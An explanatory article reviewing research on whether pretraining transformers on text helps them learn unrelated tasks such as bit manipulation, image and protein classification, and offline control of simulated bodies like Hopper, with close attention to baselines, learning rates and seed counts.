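# Transfer from language pretraining to control, reasoning and other non-language tasks

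## What is cross-domain transfer, and why is transfer from text surprising?

Cross-domain transfer is the effect that training a neural network on one kind of data has on how well, or how quickly, it later learns from a different kind. For example, a network might train first on English prose and then on the joint angles of a simulated robot. Researchers measure transfer by comparing this network with one that starts the later training from random weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is called random initialisation. Transfer can be positive, zero or negative.

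Since 2021, several groups have reported positive transfer from text to tasks that don't involve text. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, kept most of a text-trained model fixed and still got it to classify images and proteins. Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a small model on Wikipedia before teaching it to control simulated bodies, and reported faster learning and higher scores. Researchers disagree about whether these results are due to the text.

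### How a language model learns

Pretraining is the first, long training of a model on a large general dataset. For most of the models in this literature it consists of next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training nudges the weights so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the loss (the quantity that training reduces) at position $t$ as the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct next token:

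$$L_t = -\log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

The loss on a word is 0.69 if the model gave that word a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

Almost all the models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in detail in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (768 in the smallest version of GPT-2, the OpenAI language model that many of these experiments start from). Attention layers move information between positions. At each position, the layer compares the current vector with the earlier ones and takes a weighted sum of what they contain, with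 more weight on the closer matches. This lets the model make the verb in "the keys to the cabinet are" agree with "keys", four words back. Feedforward layers process each position separately, using the same weights at every position. Layer norm rescales a vector to keep its numbers in a range that suits training, then applies a learned scale and shift. Residual connections add each layer's output to its input, so the layer modifies the vector rather than replacing it.

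Only a language model's embedding and output layers deal with words. The layers between them operate on vectors of one fixed length, and they process a vector the same way whether it came from the word "chicken" or the angle of a knee. This makes transfer experiments with non-language tasks possible.

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a specific task, changing all or only some of its weights. Freezing a layer means keeping its pretrained weights fixed while other parts of the model train. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

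### How a hopping robot becomes a sequence

Researchers have to cut non-text data into an ordered list of pieces before a transformer can process it. Lu and colleagues cut a 32 × 32 image of a handwritten digit into 64 patches of 4 × 4 pixels, which gives 64 tokens of 16 numbers each. For proteins, they used one token per amino acid. A new input layer, in their case a single matrix trained from scratch, then converts each token into a vector of the length the transformer requires.

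In control tasks, reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that collect as much reward as possible, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, some of which may be quite bad. Many older methods estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) instead treated the recordings as sequences to predict, much as a language model treats sentences.

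One standard control test is the Hopper. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation describes a flat, one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot, joined by three hinges. At each step the controller receives 11 numbers: the height of the torso, four angles, and six velocities. It outputs three numbers between −1 and 1, the torques on the hinges. The reward for a step is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a tiny penalty for large torques. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds, and it ends early if the figure falls. A hopper that stays up for all eight seconds at two metres per second therefore collects a reward of about 3,000.

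The Decision Transformer also needs a number called the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from the present step to the end of the episode:

$$\hat{R}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

If an episode earned 3,000 in total and the first step earned 3, the return-to-go is 3,000 at step one and 2,997 at step two. In a recording this is easy to work out, since the whole episode has already happened. Each step then becomes three tokens: the return-to-go (one number), the state $s_t$ (11 numbers) and the action $a_t$ (three numbers). Each type of token has its own input layer. The recording now reads

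$$\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \dots$$

For Hopper, Chen and colleagues gave the model the 20 most recent steps at a time, or 60 tokens, which cover about a sixth of a second of hopping.

Training asks the network to predict each recorded action from the tokens before it. Torques are continuous quantities, so a probability for each item in a vocabulary would make little sense, and the loss is the squared error between the recorded action $a_t$ and the predicted action $\hat{a}_t$, averaged over the $K$ steps in view:

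$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \lVert a_t - \hat{a}_t \rVert^2$$

Suppose the recorded torques were 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and the network produced 0.4, 0 and 0.1. The squared error for that step is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.05.

Future rewards are unknown when the trained model has to act, so the user supplies a target total instead. Chen and colleagues set a target of 3,600 on Hopper, equivalent to moving at roughly 2.6 metres a second for a full episode. After every step, the program subtracts the reward just earned and feeds the remainder back into the model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the method in this form and says the desired return "acts like a command".

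The original Decision Transformer started from random weights. But its middle layers are the same kind that language models use, and it also learns by predicting what comes next, so starting it from a language model's weights was an obvious thing to try.

### Where the puzzle lies

People use "transfer from language models" for several different things, and most of them are not very mysterious.

One kind is transfer with shared content, where the pretraining text describes the later task. A household robot that has to put the milk away benefits from a model trained on many thousands of statements that milk goes in the fridge. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points to work that uses pretrained language models for planning, interactive decision-making and robotics, and much of that work can draw on this sort of knowledge. The size of the benefit is an open empirical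 question, but it is clear where a benefit could come from.

Another way is to rewrite the task as text and let the model solve it in the prompt. One could type out the Hopper's 11 numbers as digits, add some examples of good torques, and ask for the next three. Jurafsky and Martin call learning from a prompt in-context learning, and stress that it changes only the context and the activity inside the network, not the weights. The results can be impressive, but the model is still doing language modelling. It can use whatever it has picked up about numbers, patterns and perhaps even MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind Hopper, since MuJoCo's documentation is on the web.

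Transfer is more surprising when the two tasks share no content. When a pretrained language model is trained to make a leg hop, the joint angles enter as raw numbers through a new input layer, and the torques leave through a new output layer. No word or fact from the pretraining data appears in the task, which is why Reid and colleagues could describe their control problems as ones "that have no relations to language". The model loses its vocabulary and keeps only the middle of the network, whose weights were trained to predict English. It is hard to say in advance why those weights should work better than random ones for making a leg hop. They could easily work worse, since the network might first have to unlearn them. The survey *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning by Transformer* (2022) notes that starting from a model trained on images did hurt control, and attributes this to the large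 difference between modelling images and modelling trajectories.

Lu and colleagues guessed that attention layers trained on a lot of data learn ways of processing a sequence that are useful for any sequence. One example would be looking up an earlier item and comparing it with the current one. Another possibility is that pretraining helps mainly by making the weights easier to train further. In that case, almost any pretraining data may work, and text just happened to be what people tried.

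The question matters for AI safety because developers partly control what a model can do by choosing its training data. Data filtering, the removal of chosen documents from the training set, relies on the assumption that a skill comes from text about that skill. If skills can also come from unrelated data, developers may not be able to tell from a list of a model's training data what it can do or could quickly learn to do. However, better control of a simulated hopping robot is far from a dangerous capability, and how serious the concern is depends on how large the transfer effect is and what causes it.

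### What a claim of transfer needs

There are three common ways to measure transfer. The most obvious is the final score. In control, researchers usually report a normalised score, which Reid and colleagues compute as

$$100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Even here there is a choice to make. Some papers report the best score a model reached at any time during fine-tuning. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that finding the best moment requires trying the model out in the environment, which is exactly what offline learning rules out, and prefers the average of the last few evaluations.

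Researchers also count the training steps (or hours) a model needs to converge, meaning to stop improving much. Reid and colleagues count a model as converged when the average score comes within two normalised points of the best score. If "best" means the model's own best, a model that levels off early at a mediocre score will look fast. Counting the steps each model needs to reach the same target is safer, as Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) did in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*. The remaining measure is the amount of data, such as recorded episodes or labelled images, that a model needs to reach a given score. This matters most where data is expensive, as with real robots.

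Different measures of transfer can lead to different conclusions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rothermel and colleagues got 77.7% accuracy from a fully fine-tuned text-trained model and 77.8% from the same model started from random weights. By final score there was no transfer, but the text-trained model needed fewer training steps to reach the same target.

To show that text pretraining improved a score, an experiment must at least compare the pretrained model with a randomly initialised one that has the same architecture and is treated the same way afterwards. If the pretrained model has frozen layers, the comparison should include a random model with those layers frozen too. Otherwise, the experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of freezing.

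The comparison with random weights shows only that pretraining had an effect. Attributing that effect to language also requires a comparison with models pretrained on other data, ideally data with no meaning. The synthetic-data experiments from 2023 included this control for the Decision Transformer, and pretraining on random token sequences gave at least as large a gain as pretraining on Wikipedia. I think this control greatly changes how the earlier results should be read.

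A more mundane problem is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. The best rate for a pretrained network may be poor for a randomly initialized one. Lu and colleagues used a single rate, 0.001, for nearly all their tasks. Rothermel and colleagues reran four of those tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, and the ranking of frozen and fully trained models reversed at lower rates. On one task, the models ranked in a different order at each rate tested between 0.00001 and 0.001.

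Results in control also vary a great deal with the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the initial weights. Reid and colleagues used three seeds, and the synthetic-data experiments used 20. In the 20-seed experiments, a Decision Transformer without pretraining averaged 46.7 on one Hopper dataset, with a standard deviation of 10.6 between seeds. An average over three such runs has a standard error of about 6 points, compared with about 2.4 for 20 runs, so a five-point gain on that dataset would be indistinguishable from chance in a three-seed comparison.

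## Can a frozen text-trained model handle bits, lists, images and proteins?

In 2021 Lu and colleagues tested an extreme case of transfer, in which the pretraining text and the new tasks shared no content. They froze GPT-2's attention and feedforward layers and trained only the few remaining weights on bit strings, nested lists, photographs and proteins. They reported that this "frozen pretrained transformer" did about as well as transformers trained in full on each task. In the same year, Rothermel and colleagues showed that this result depended on the learning rate. The more modest finding that frozen layers trained on text work better than frozen random ones did hold up.

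### Training less than a thousandth of the network

Training still updates four small parts of the network. A new input layer turns each piece of data into a vector, and a new output layer turns the vector at the last position into an answer. The other two parts are the positional embeddings, which mark each token's place in the sequence, and the scale and shift numbers in every layer norm. In the 12-layer GPT-2 on CIFAR-10, the four parts contain about 106,000 of the 124 million weights, or 0.086%.

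The input and output layers process each position separately, so only the frozen attention layers can move information between positions. Any comparison between two parts of the input therefore has to happen in those layers, which makes the design a fairly clean test of what they can already do.

"Frozen" slightly overstates how little of the model was trained. When Lu and colleagues trained only the output layer, the text-trained model got 25% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10%. Also training the layer norm parameters raised this to 54%, adding the input layer raised it to 60%, and adding the positional embeddings raised it to 68%. On one of the bit tasks, training the layer norm parameters raised accuracy from 56%, slightly better than chance, to 98%. There are only about 37,000 of these parameters, but they can strengthen or weaken features at 24 points in the network.

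### The seven tasks

In the bit memory task, the model receives five strings of 1,000 bits each, and then a copy of one of them with about half of its bits hidden. It has to output the complete string. Each token holds 50 bits, so the five strings take up 100 tokens and the copy another 20. The model can solve the task by finding the string that matches the visible bits and copying the hidden ones from it.

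In bit XOR, the model receives two strings of five bits, one bit at a time, and has to output a 1 wherever they differ. For 10110 and 00111 the answer is 10001.

ListOps consists of nested operations on single digits. In [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0], the inner bracket gives 2, so the answer is the largest of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is 4. The answer is always a digit from 0 to 9. The benchmark's problems are hundreds of tokens long, so a model has to keep track of which bracket each number belongs to.

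Three tasks use images. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the model receives each image as 64 patches. The third task is a harder version of CIFAR-10 from the Long Range Arena, a benchmark for long sequences. This version converts each image to greyscale and feeds it in one pixel at a time, which gives 1,024 tokens. Vertically adjacent pixels are 32 positions apart in this sequence, and the model has to learn from the data that they are neighbours.

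The last task is remote homology detection. Given a chain of amino acids, the model picks the protein's fold (its overall three-dimensional shape) from 1,195 possibilities. The test proteins come from evolutionary groups that are missing from the training data, so the model can't rely on matching them to close relatives.

Lu and colleagues compared the frozen model with fully trained transformers. Both scored 100% on the two bit tasks, and they scored nearly the same on ListOps (38.4% for the frozen model against 38% for the fully trained one). The frozen model did better on CIFAR-10 (72.1% against 70.3%) and protein folds (12.7% against 9%), but worse on MNIST (98.0% against 99.1%) and CIFAR-10 by pixel (38.6% against 42%).

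These pairs are less closely matched than they look. The 72.1% on CIFAR-10 came from a frozen GPT-2 with 36 layers, while the fully trained model had three. With 12 layers, the frozen model got 68.2%. The fully trained scores on ListOps, the pixel task and proteins came from other groups' publications. Lu and colleagues explained that fully trained 12-layer transformers were hard to train on such small datasets and tended to diverge or overfit. In hindsight, this difficulty suggested a possible problem with the training settings.

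### Text against bits, images and random weights

The more informative experiment varied the pretraining of the frozen layers while keeping the architecture nearly constant. One model had GPT-2's text-trained weights, another had random weights, and a third had first been trained on the bit memory task. The fourth was a Vision Transformer, a similar network for images, trained on a very large set of labelled photographs. The table shows the test accuracies, in percent, reported by Lu and colleagues.

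| Frozen layers trained on | Bit memory | Bit XOR | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 by pixel | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100 | 100 | 38.4 | 98.0 | 68.2 | 38.6 | 12.7 |
| Nothing (random) | 75.8 | 100 | 34.3 | 91.7 | 61.7 | 36.1 | 9.3 |
| Bit memory | 100 | 100 | 35.4 | 97.8 | 62.6 | 36.7 | 7.8 |
| Images | 100 | 100 | 37.4 | 97.8 | 72.5 | 43.0 | 7.5 |

Pretraining on text beat random weights on six tasks and tied on the seventh, but image pretraining did best on both versions of CIFAR-10, as one would expect. On ListOps, image pretraining gave three quarters of the gain from text, even though photographs are no more related to nested lists than English prose is.

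The protein task offers the strongest evidence that pretraining on text has a special benefit, since the models trained on bits and images both did worse there than the randomly initialized model. Lu and colleagues suggested that proteins resemble language, with discrete units and a kind of grammar. That may be right, but they state in the version of their study published in 2022 that each accuracy comes from a single seed, and a three-point gap between single runs is weak evidence for their explanation.

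The bit-trained model's performance is evidence against the idea that any pretraining is enough. It nearly matched the text-trained GPT-2 on MNIST but gained less than one point over random weights on CIFAR-10. However, GPT-2 had trained on a huge, varied collection of web pages, while the bit model had learned one narrow task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of language from the effect of larger and more varied training data.

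Text pretraining alone also isn't enough. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with other text-trained models, BERT scored about the same on ListOps (38.3%), but T5 scored 15.4% and Longformer 17.0%, both less than half the score of a randomly initialized GPT-2.

The text-trained model often converged faster too. On bit XOR it took about 500 steps, compared with about 20,000 for the random model, and on ListOps it took 2,000 compared with 6,000. It was no faster on CIFAR-10 or proteins.

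### Why random layers already do well

A frozen transformer with random weights solved XOR perfectly and classified 61.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Much of this performance seems to come from the transformer architecture. Lu and colleagues also tested a frozen random LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, with the same depth and trainable parts. It got 43.5% on CIFAR-10. Replacing the LSTM with the random transformer added 18 points, and using text-trained weights added another 6.5.

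Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, went further and trained only the embedding and output layers of random two-layer transformers. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, these models reached 100% on modular addition, adding ten-digit numbers, looking up a value in a list and recognising balanced brackets. With vectors of 16 numbers, they mostly failed, scoring 1.3% on modular addition. Zhong and Andreas think a wide random network already contains many different computations, and that training the embeddings finds an input encoding that uses a suitable one.

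Random transformers have limits. When Zhong and Andreas asked models to memorise arbitrary pairs of inputs and outputs, a fully trained transformer learned 80.5% of them and a random one 4.5%. But on simple, regular tasks such as XOR, a perfect score from a frozen text-trained model is almost no evidence that training on text helped. To judge that, we need to know how far it outscores a frozen random model.

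### The learning-rate reply

Rothermel and colleagues repeated four of the seven tasks with the 12-layer GPT-2. They left out the bit tasks, which the original models had already solved, and the protein task, which the released code did not support. They tested text-trained and random weights, each with frozen and fully trained layers, and searched learning rates separately for each of the four combinations, with three seeds. They chose the best rate and the stopping point on separate validation data, which the original code did not have.

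Rothermel and colleagues also found that ListOps was broken. Its problems are 500 to 2,000 tokens long, but the code cut every one of them off at 512. It also dropped the closing brackets, which show where each list ends. For example, [MAX 1 [MIN 2 3] 0] equals 2, but it would equal 1 if the inner list also contained the 0. Many problems were therefore impossible to solve, which is probably partly why so many different models scored a little under 40%. They restored the brackets and let the model take in 2,000 tokens.

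Their results, in percent with standard errors, were:

| Model | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 38.9 ± 0.3 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 61.8 ± 0.2 | 44.2 ± 0.3 |
| Frozen, text | 46.1 ± 0.3 | 98.5 ± 0.1 | 66.3 ± 0.0 | 54.7 ± 1.4 |
| Fully trained from random | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 98.7 ± 0.0 | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 62.0 ± 0.7 |
| Fully trained from text | 56.3 ± 0.9 | 99.0 ± 0.0 | 77.7 ± 0.1 | 67.8 ± 0.3 |

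The frozen text-trained model scored lower than a model trained from scratch on all four tasks. It was 11.5 points behind on both ListOps and CIFAR-10, 7.3 points behind on the pixel task, and 0.2 points behind on MNIST, where every model does well.

The frozen model's main problem on CIFAR-10 was that it couldn't fit the data. By the end of training it classified only 67.8% of its training images correctly, while the fully trained text model got 98.7% right. Lu and colleagues had noticed this underfitting and considered it promising, since a bigger frozen model would have room to improve. Their frozen models did improve with size, from 68.2% with 12 layers to 72.1% with 36, but a 12-layer model trained from scratch with a suitable learning rate reaches 77.8%.

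### How one learning rate reversed the ranking

Lu and colleagues trained all their transformers at a learning rate of 0.001, PyTorch's default, except on proteins, where 0.0001 worked better. Using the same rate for frozen and fully trained transformers made the comparison unfair, because the two need very different rates.

Both groups trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales updates so that each weight changes by very roughly the learning rate at each step. GPT-2's weights start with a typical size of 0.02, so at a learning rate of 0.001 a single step can change a weight by about a twentieth of its usual size. A frozen model can tolerate this because only 106,000 weights change. When the whole model is trained, all 124 million weights can change that much at once. Each layer's inputs then shift at the same time as its own weights, and training easily becomes unstable.

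When Lu and colleagues unfroze every layer of the text-trained model and kept the learning rate at 0.001, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.2% to 32.9%. They acknowledged that keeping the rate was "suboptimal". Rothermel and colleagues trained the same 12-layer model in full at a better rate and got 77.7%. In their sweep of learning rates, the accuracy of fully trained models dropped steeply just above 0.001. On the pixel task, any lower rate would have put full training ahead of the frozen model.

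So the original comparison measured the frozen model close to its best and the fully trained model at the edge of collapse.

The single learning rate also distorted the gap between text-trained and random frozen models, which is the measure of transfer. On MNIST this gap was 6.3 points in the original study and 0.5 points after the sweep, because the random model rose from 91.7% to 98.0%. On the pixel task the gap grew from 2.5 points to 10.5. Other training details also differed between the two studies, so the learning rate may not account for all of this. Still, the 2021 figures are a poor guide to the size of the transfer, even where they show the correct direction.

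The same problem still affects comparisons of fine-tuning methods for language models. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) reports tests on a Llama model with a billion weights. In one standard set-up for LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, the best learning rate was more than ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. In another set-up, the two rates were equal. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports similar differences between variants of LoRA, one of which needed a lower rate than the original method on every model and task.

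*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for sorting prompts into safe and unsafe. With learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 2.06 points higher. A later sweep of learning rates found that the fixed rates had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. LoRA therefore lost more from a poorly chosen learning rate than the original gap between the two methods.

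### What survives

Contrary to earlier claims, frozen text-trained layers did not match full training on the four tasks that Rothermel and colleagues repeated, and unfreezing the attention layers did not do harm.

Text-trained frozen layers still outperform random ones on all four tasks after a fair search over learning rates. On three of the tasks, the advantage is between 4.5 and 10.5 points, with small errors. GPT-2's middle layers contain something useful for lists and images that random layers lack.

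For someone who wants the best model, the relevant comparison is between the two fully trained rows, where the benefit of text pretraining is inconsistent. Starting from text gained 5.8 points on the pixel task and 0.3 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 in patches, the scores were practically equal. On ListOps, the text-trained model scored 1.3 points lower, which is within the error.

Text pretraining had a clearer effect on speed. Rothermel and colleagues counted the steps that each fully trained model needed to match the best score of the frozen text-trained model:

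| Starting weights | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100,000 | 110,000 | 70,000 | 180,000 |
| Text | 190,000 | 46,000 | 43,000 | 53,000 |

Starting from text-pretrained weights cut the number of training steps by more than a third on CIFAR-10 and by more than two thirds on the pixel task, but nearly doubled it on ListOps. ListOps, with its brackets and nesting, is the most language-like of the four tasks, yet it is the one where a fully trained model gained nothing from text pretraining. This counts slightly against the theory of universal computation.

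The protein result is uncertain because Rothermel and colleagues did not test it. They also did not rerun the models pretrained on bits and images, so these two studies don't show whether text pretraining would still outperform bit-memory pretraining if each model had its own learning rate. In the version they published in 2022, Lu and colleagues kept the learning rate of 0.001, still described the frozen models as competitive with fully trained ones, and did not cite the reply.

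### Larger models, 2026

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a better language model might have more useful layers. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) tested this with Gemma 4 31B, Google's 60-layer open-weight model. Bektursun froze six middle layers, which hold almost three billion weights, and trained a small interface around them on strings of bits. The tests used sequences of length 30, longer than those in training, and measured the share of wrong bits, which is 0.5 for guessing.

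The text-trained layers clearly beat frozen random ones. When copying a string, they got 0.18 of the bits wrong, compared with 0.28 and 0.31 for two random networks. In binary addition, the error was 0.21 against 0.38. On Rule 90, a simple cellular automaton in which each cell's next value is the XOR of its two neighbours, the text-trained layers had an error of 0.25, while the random ones stayed close to guessing. This is a modest replication, with two to six seeds per result and a single independent author, but it agrees with the 2021 finding on a model more than 200 times the size of the GPT-2 used then.

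Bektursun's results also agree with the reply. A transformer with only 6.4 million weights, trained from scratch, had lower error than the frozen Gemma layers at copying (0.07 against 0.19) and at a task with two kinds of nested brackets (0.001 against 0.027). Gemma did much better on associative recall, where the model has to look up the item that goes with a given key. Its error was 0.05, while the small transformer was barely better than guessing. That gap may reflect poor training of the small transformer rather than a benefit from text. Bektursun tried just two learning rates for it, and Zhong and Andreas's fully trained two-layer transformers solved a similar lookup task perfectly when they were wide enough. Bektursun also kept the Gemma layers frozen, so there is no counterpart to the fully trained text model that did best in 2021.

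In *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, Luo and Shen (2026) did train all the layers, using only images. Pretraining on text raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.0% to 87.1% for a GPT-2 with 355 million weights, and from 79.7% to 89.4% for a Llama 3.2 with a billion. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the gains were 2.3 and 3.7 points respectively.

A large part of Llama's jump of almost ten points probably comes from a weak baseline, since the Llama trained from scratch did worse than the much smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch. The jump is therefore weak evidence that transfer grows quickly with model size. Text-trained Llama beats the better of the two scratch models by 3.4 points. Luo and Shen also used one learning rate, again 0.001, for both starting points. They varied the rate in a separate test of a simple classifier on top of the network, but not in this comparison. A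 full sweep of learning rates would be useful, five years after Rothermel and colleagues' reply.

Weak baselines may explain some of the surviving gain on the pixel task too. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) followed earlier work by Amos, Berant and Gupta. Using no outside data, they trained a transformer to fill in hidden parts of the task's own inputs before training it on the labels. Accuracy rose from 50% to 72% on pixel-by-pixel CIFAR-10 and from 40% to 56% on ListOps. Pretraining on another dataset in the same benchmark gave some of the benefit.

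They also froze the attention layers at random values and trained everything else from scratch. ListOps accuracy did not change, and accuracy on the pixel task rose by three points, so training on labels alone had taught the attention layers in these models almost nothing useful. The transformers differ from GPT-2, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the 5.8 points that text pretraining added in 2021. But if attention layers learn this badly from labels, almost any earlier training in prediction might help them, not just training on English text.

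## Does reading Wikipedia help a model learn to control a simulated body?

Pretraining on Wikipedia makes a Decision Transformer slightly better at controlling simulated bodies, but pretraining on random symbols helps at least as much. Reid and colleagues reported the gain from Wikipedia in 2022. In 2023, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with many more runs and with meaningless data, in *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Shi, Liu and colleagues got much larger gains with GPT-2, but most of the improvement came from their network's design, not the text.

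Control is a harder test of transfer than the image and list tasks that Lu and colleagues used, which each require one choice from a fixed set of answers. A controller has to output exact torques at every step, and a few bad ones can tip the body over.

### Starting a Decision Transformer from text

Reid and colleagues built a model with the same architecture as the Decision Transformer, which has three layers, vectors of 128 numbers and about 600,000 weights. They trained it for six hours to predict the next token in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million tokens, and called it ChibiT. They then gave it new input layers for returns, states and actions, and fine-tuned the whole network on recorded behaviour.

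They did the same with three larger models: GPT-2, the text encoder of CLIP, and ImageGPT (iGPT). CLIP's encoder had learned to match captions with pictures. ImageGPT has GPT-2's architecture but had learned to predict the next pixel of an image.

The recordings came from D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning, and covered three simulated bodies: Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running figure. Each body has three datasets. The "medium" dataset records a controller whose training stopped early. "Medium-replay" contains everything that controller did during training up to that point, including its early falls. "Medium-expert" combines medium recordings with those of an expert controller.

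During fine-tuning, Reid and colleagues added two terms to the usual squared error on the actions:

$$L = L_{\text{MSE}} + \lambda_1 L_{\cos} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{LM}}$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss on text, so the model keeps practising language while it learns to hop. $L_{\cos}$ makes the new inputs resemble words:

$$L_{\cos} = -\sum_i \max_j \frac{I_i \cdot E_j}{\lVert I_i \rVert \, \lVert E_j \rVert}$$

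Here $I_i$ is the vector that an input layer produces for the $i$-th return, state or action, and $E_j$ is the embedding of the $j$-th word. The loss falls when each input vector points in nearly the same direction as its closest word embedding. Comparing every input with the whole vocabulary took too long, so the researchers grouped the embeddings into clusters and compared inputs with the cluster centres instead. Both $\lambda$ values shrank to zero by step 5,000 of 100,000.

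On the three medium datasets, removing the similarity loss lowered ChibiT's score by only 0.2 to 1.2 points, and removing the language loss lowered it by at most 0.7. The pretraining can therefore help even when the model isn't trained to represent joint angles similarly to words.

The averages over all nine datasets were:

| Starting weights | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (web text) | 80.1 |
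| ChibiT (Wikipedia) | 78.3 |
| CLIP text encoder (captions) | 76.3 |
| Random (Decision Transformer) | 74.7 |
| iGPT (pixels) | 3.7 |

The difference in speed looked more impressive. On the Walker2d medium-expert data, ChibiT converged in 43 minutes and the Decision Transformer in 3 hours 14 minutes. GPT-2 took 1 hour 27 minutes despite being 144 times as large. When Reid and colleagues increased the network from 600,000 weights to 84 million, the randomly initialised model tended to get worse, which they attributed to overfitting, while the text-trained one tended to improve.

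The experiments also covered four Atari games, using 1% of a large dataset of recorded play. Both text-trained models averaged slightly higher scores than the Decision Transformer on every game. On Breakout, ChibiT averaged 280 and the Decision Transformer 268, a gap much smaller than the reported spread of 64 in ChibiT's scores.

When Reid and colleagues froze ChibiT's attention and feedforward layers, its score on the medium Hopper data fell from 82.1 to 57.7, below the 67.6 of a Decision Transformer trained from scratch. The frozen model also scored below that baseline on the other two bodies. However, they trained only the input and output layers, and Lu and colleagues had found that also training the layer norms made a large difference.

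### Weak points in the comparison

Reid and colleagues copied the Decision Transformer scores behind the 74.7 from Chen and colleagues' paper instead of running that baseline themselves. Scores for most other methods came from the D4RL paper. The researchers ran the pretrained models on new code, with extra losses whose weights they tuned. They also used early stopping, which is not allowed in strictly offline learning.

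With three seeds, a lucky result on one dataset can shift the average a lot. ChibiT's nine scores add up to 33 points more than the baseline's, and 14.5 of those points come from the medium Hopper data. Wang and colleagues reran that dataset with 20 seeds and found that Wikipedia pretraining raised the score by 2.1 points, taking each run's best score as Reid and colleagues did.

Wang and colleagues also found a smaller speed-up. Reid and colleagues had timed how long each model took to come close to its own best score, running the baseline on Chen and colleagues' code and ChibiT on their own. Wang and colleagues instead counted the updates each model needed to reach the same target, 90% of the baseline's final score. On the three medium-expert datasets that Reid and colleagues had timed, the model without pretraining needed 19,300 updates on average and the Wikipedia model needed 16,700,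 about 13% fewer. But each update took roughly 70% longer with the extra losses, so the Wikipedia model would have taken longer to reach the target.

iGPT probably failed to train in Reid and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the learning rate didn't suit it. Its score of 3.7 was barely better than random behaviour, even though all of its weights were free to change. A training failure explains this better than their suggestion that language and recorded behaviour are both naturally sequential, while images have to be forced into a line of pixels. Shi and colleagues later put iGPT into their own design and tested it on Atari, where it averaged 113.6 against 117.7 for a Decision Transformer and failed badly on only one of the six datasets. Pixels are therefore a worse preparation for control than text, but the 76-point gap in the 2022 experiment is a poor measure of how much worse.

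### Pretraining on a random chain

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned with Reid and colleagues' code and ran every model themselves. They added a four-legged body called the Ant, which brought the number of datasets to 12. Their final scores average the last four evaluations of each run. They then replaced Wikipedia with the output of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one.

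Their chain has 100 symbols, called states. For each state $i$, they drew 100 random numbers $u_{i1}, \dots, u_{i100}$ between 0 and 1, one for every state that could come next, and converted them into probabilities:

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{u_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_{ik}/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how uneven the probabilities are, and was 1 by default. Once drawn, the table stays fixed. To produce pretraining data, a program picks a random starting state, then repeatedly draws the next state from the current state's row. A sequence might include 17, 62, 5, 88. The transformer learns to predict each number from the ones before it, just as ChibiT learned to predict words.

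There is very little to learn at a temperature of 1. The most likely next state is at most 2.7 times as probable as the least likely one, so every state follows every other with a probability between about 0.6% and 1.6%. A model that used the exact transition probabilities would have a perplexity of about 96, compared with 100 for one that assigned every state the same probability.

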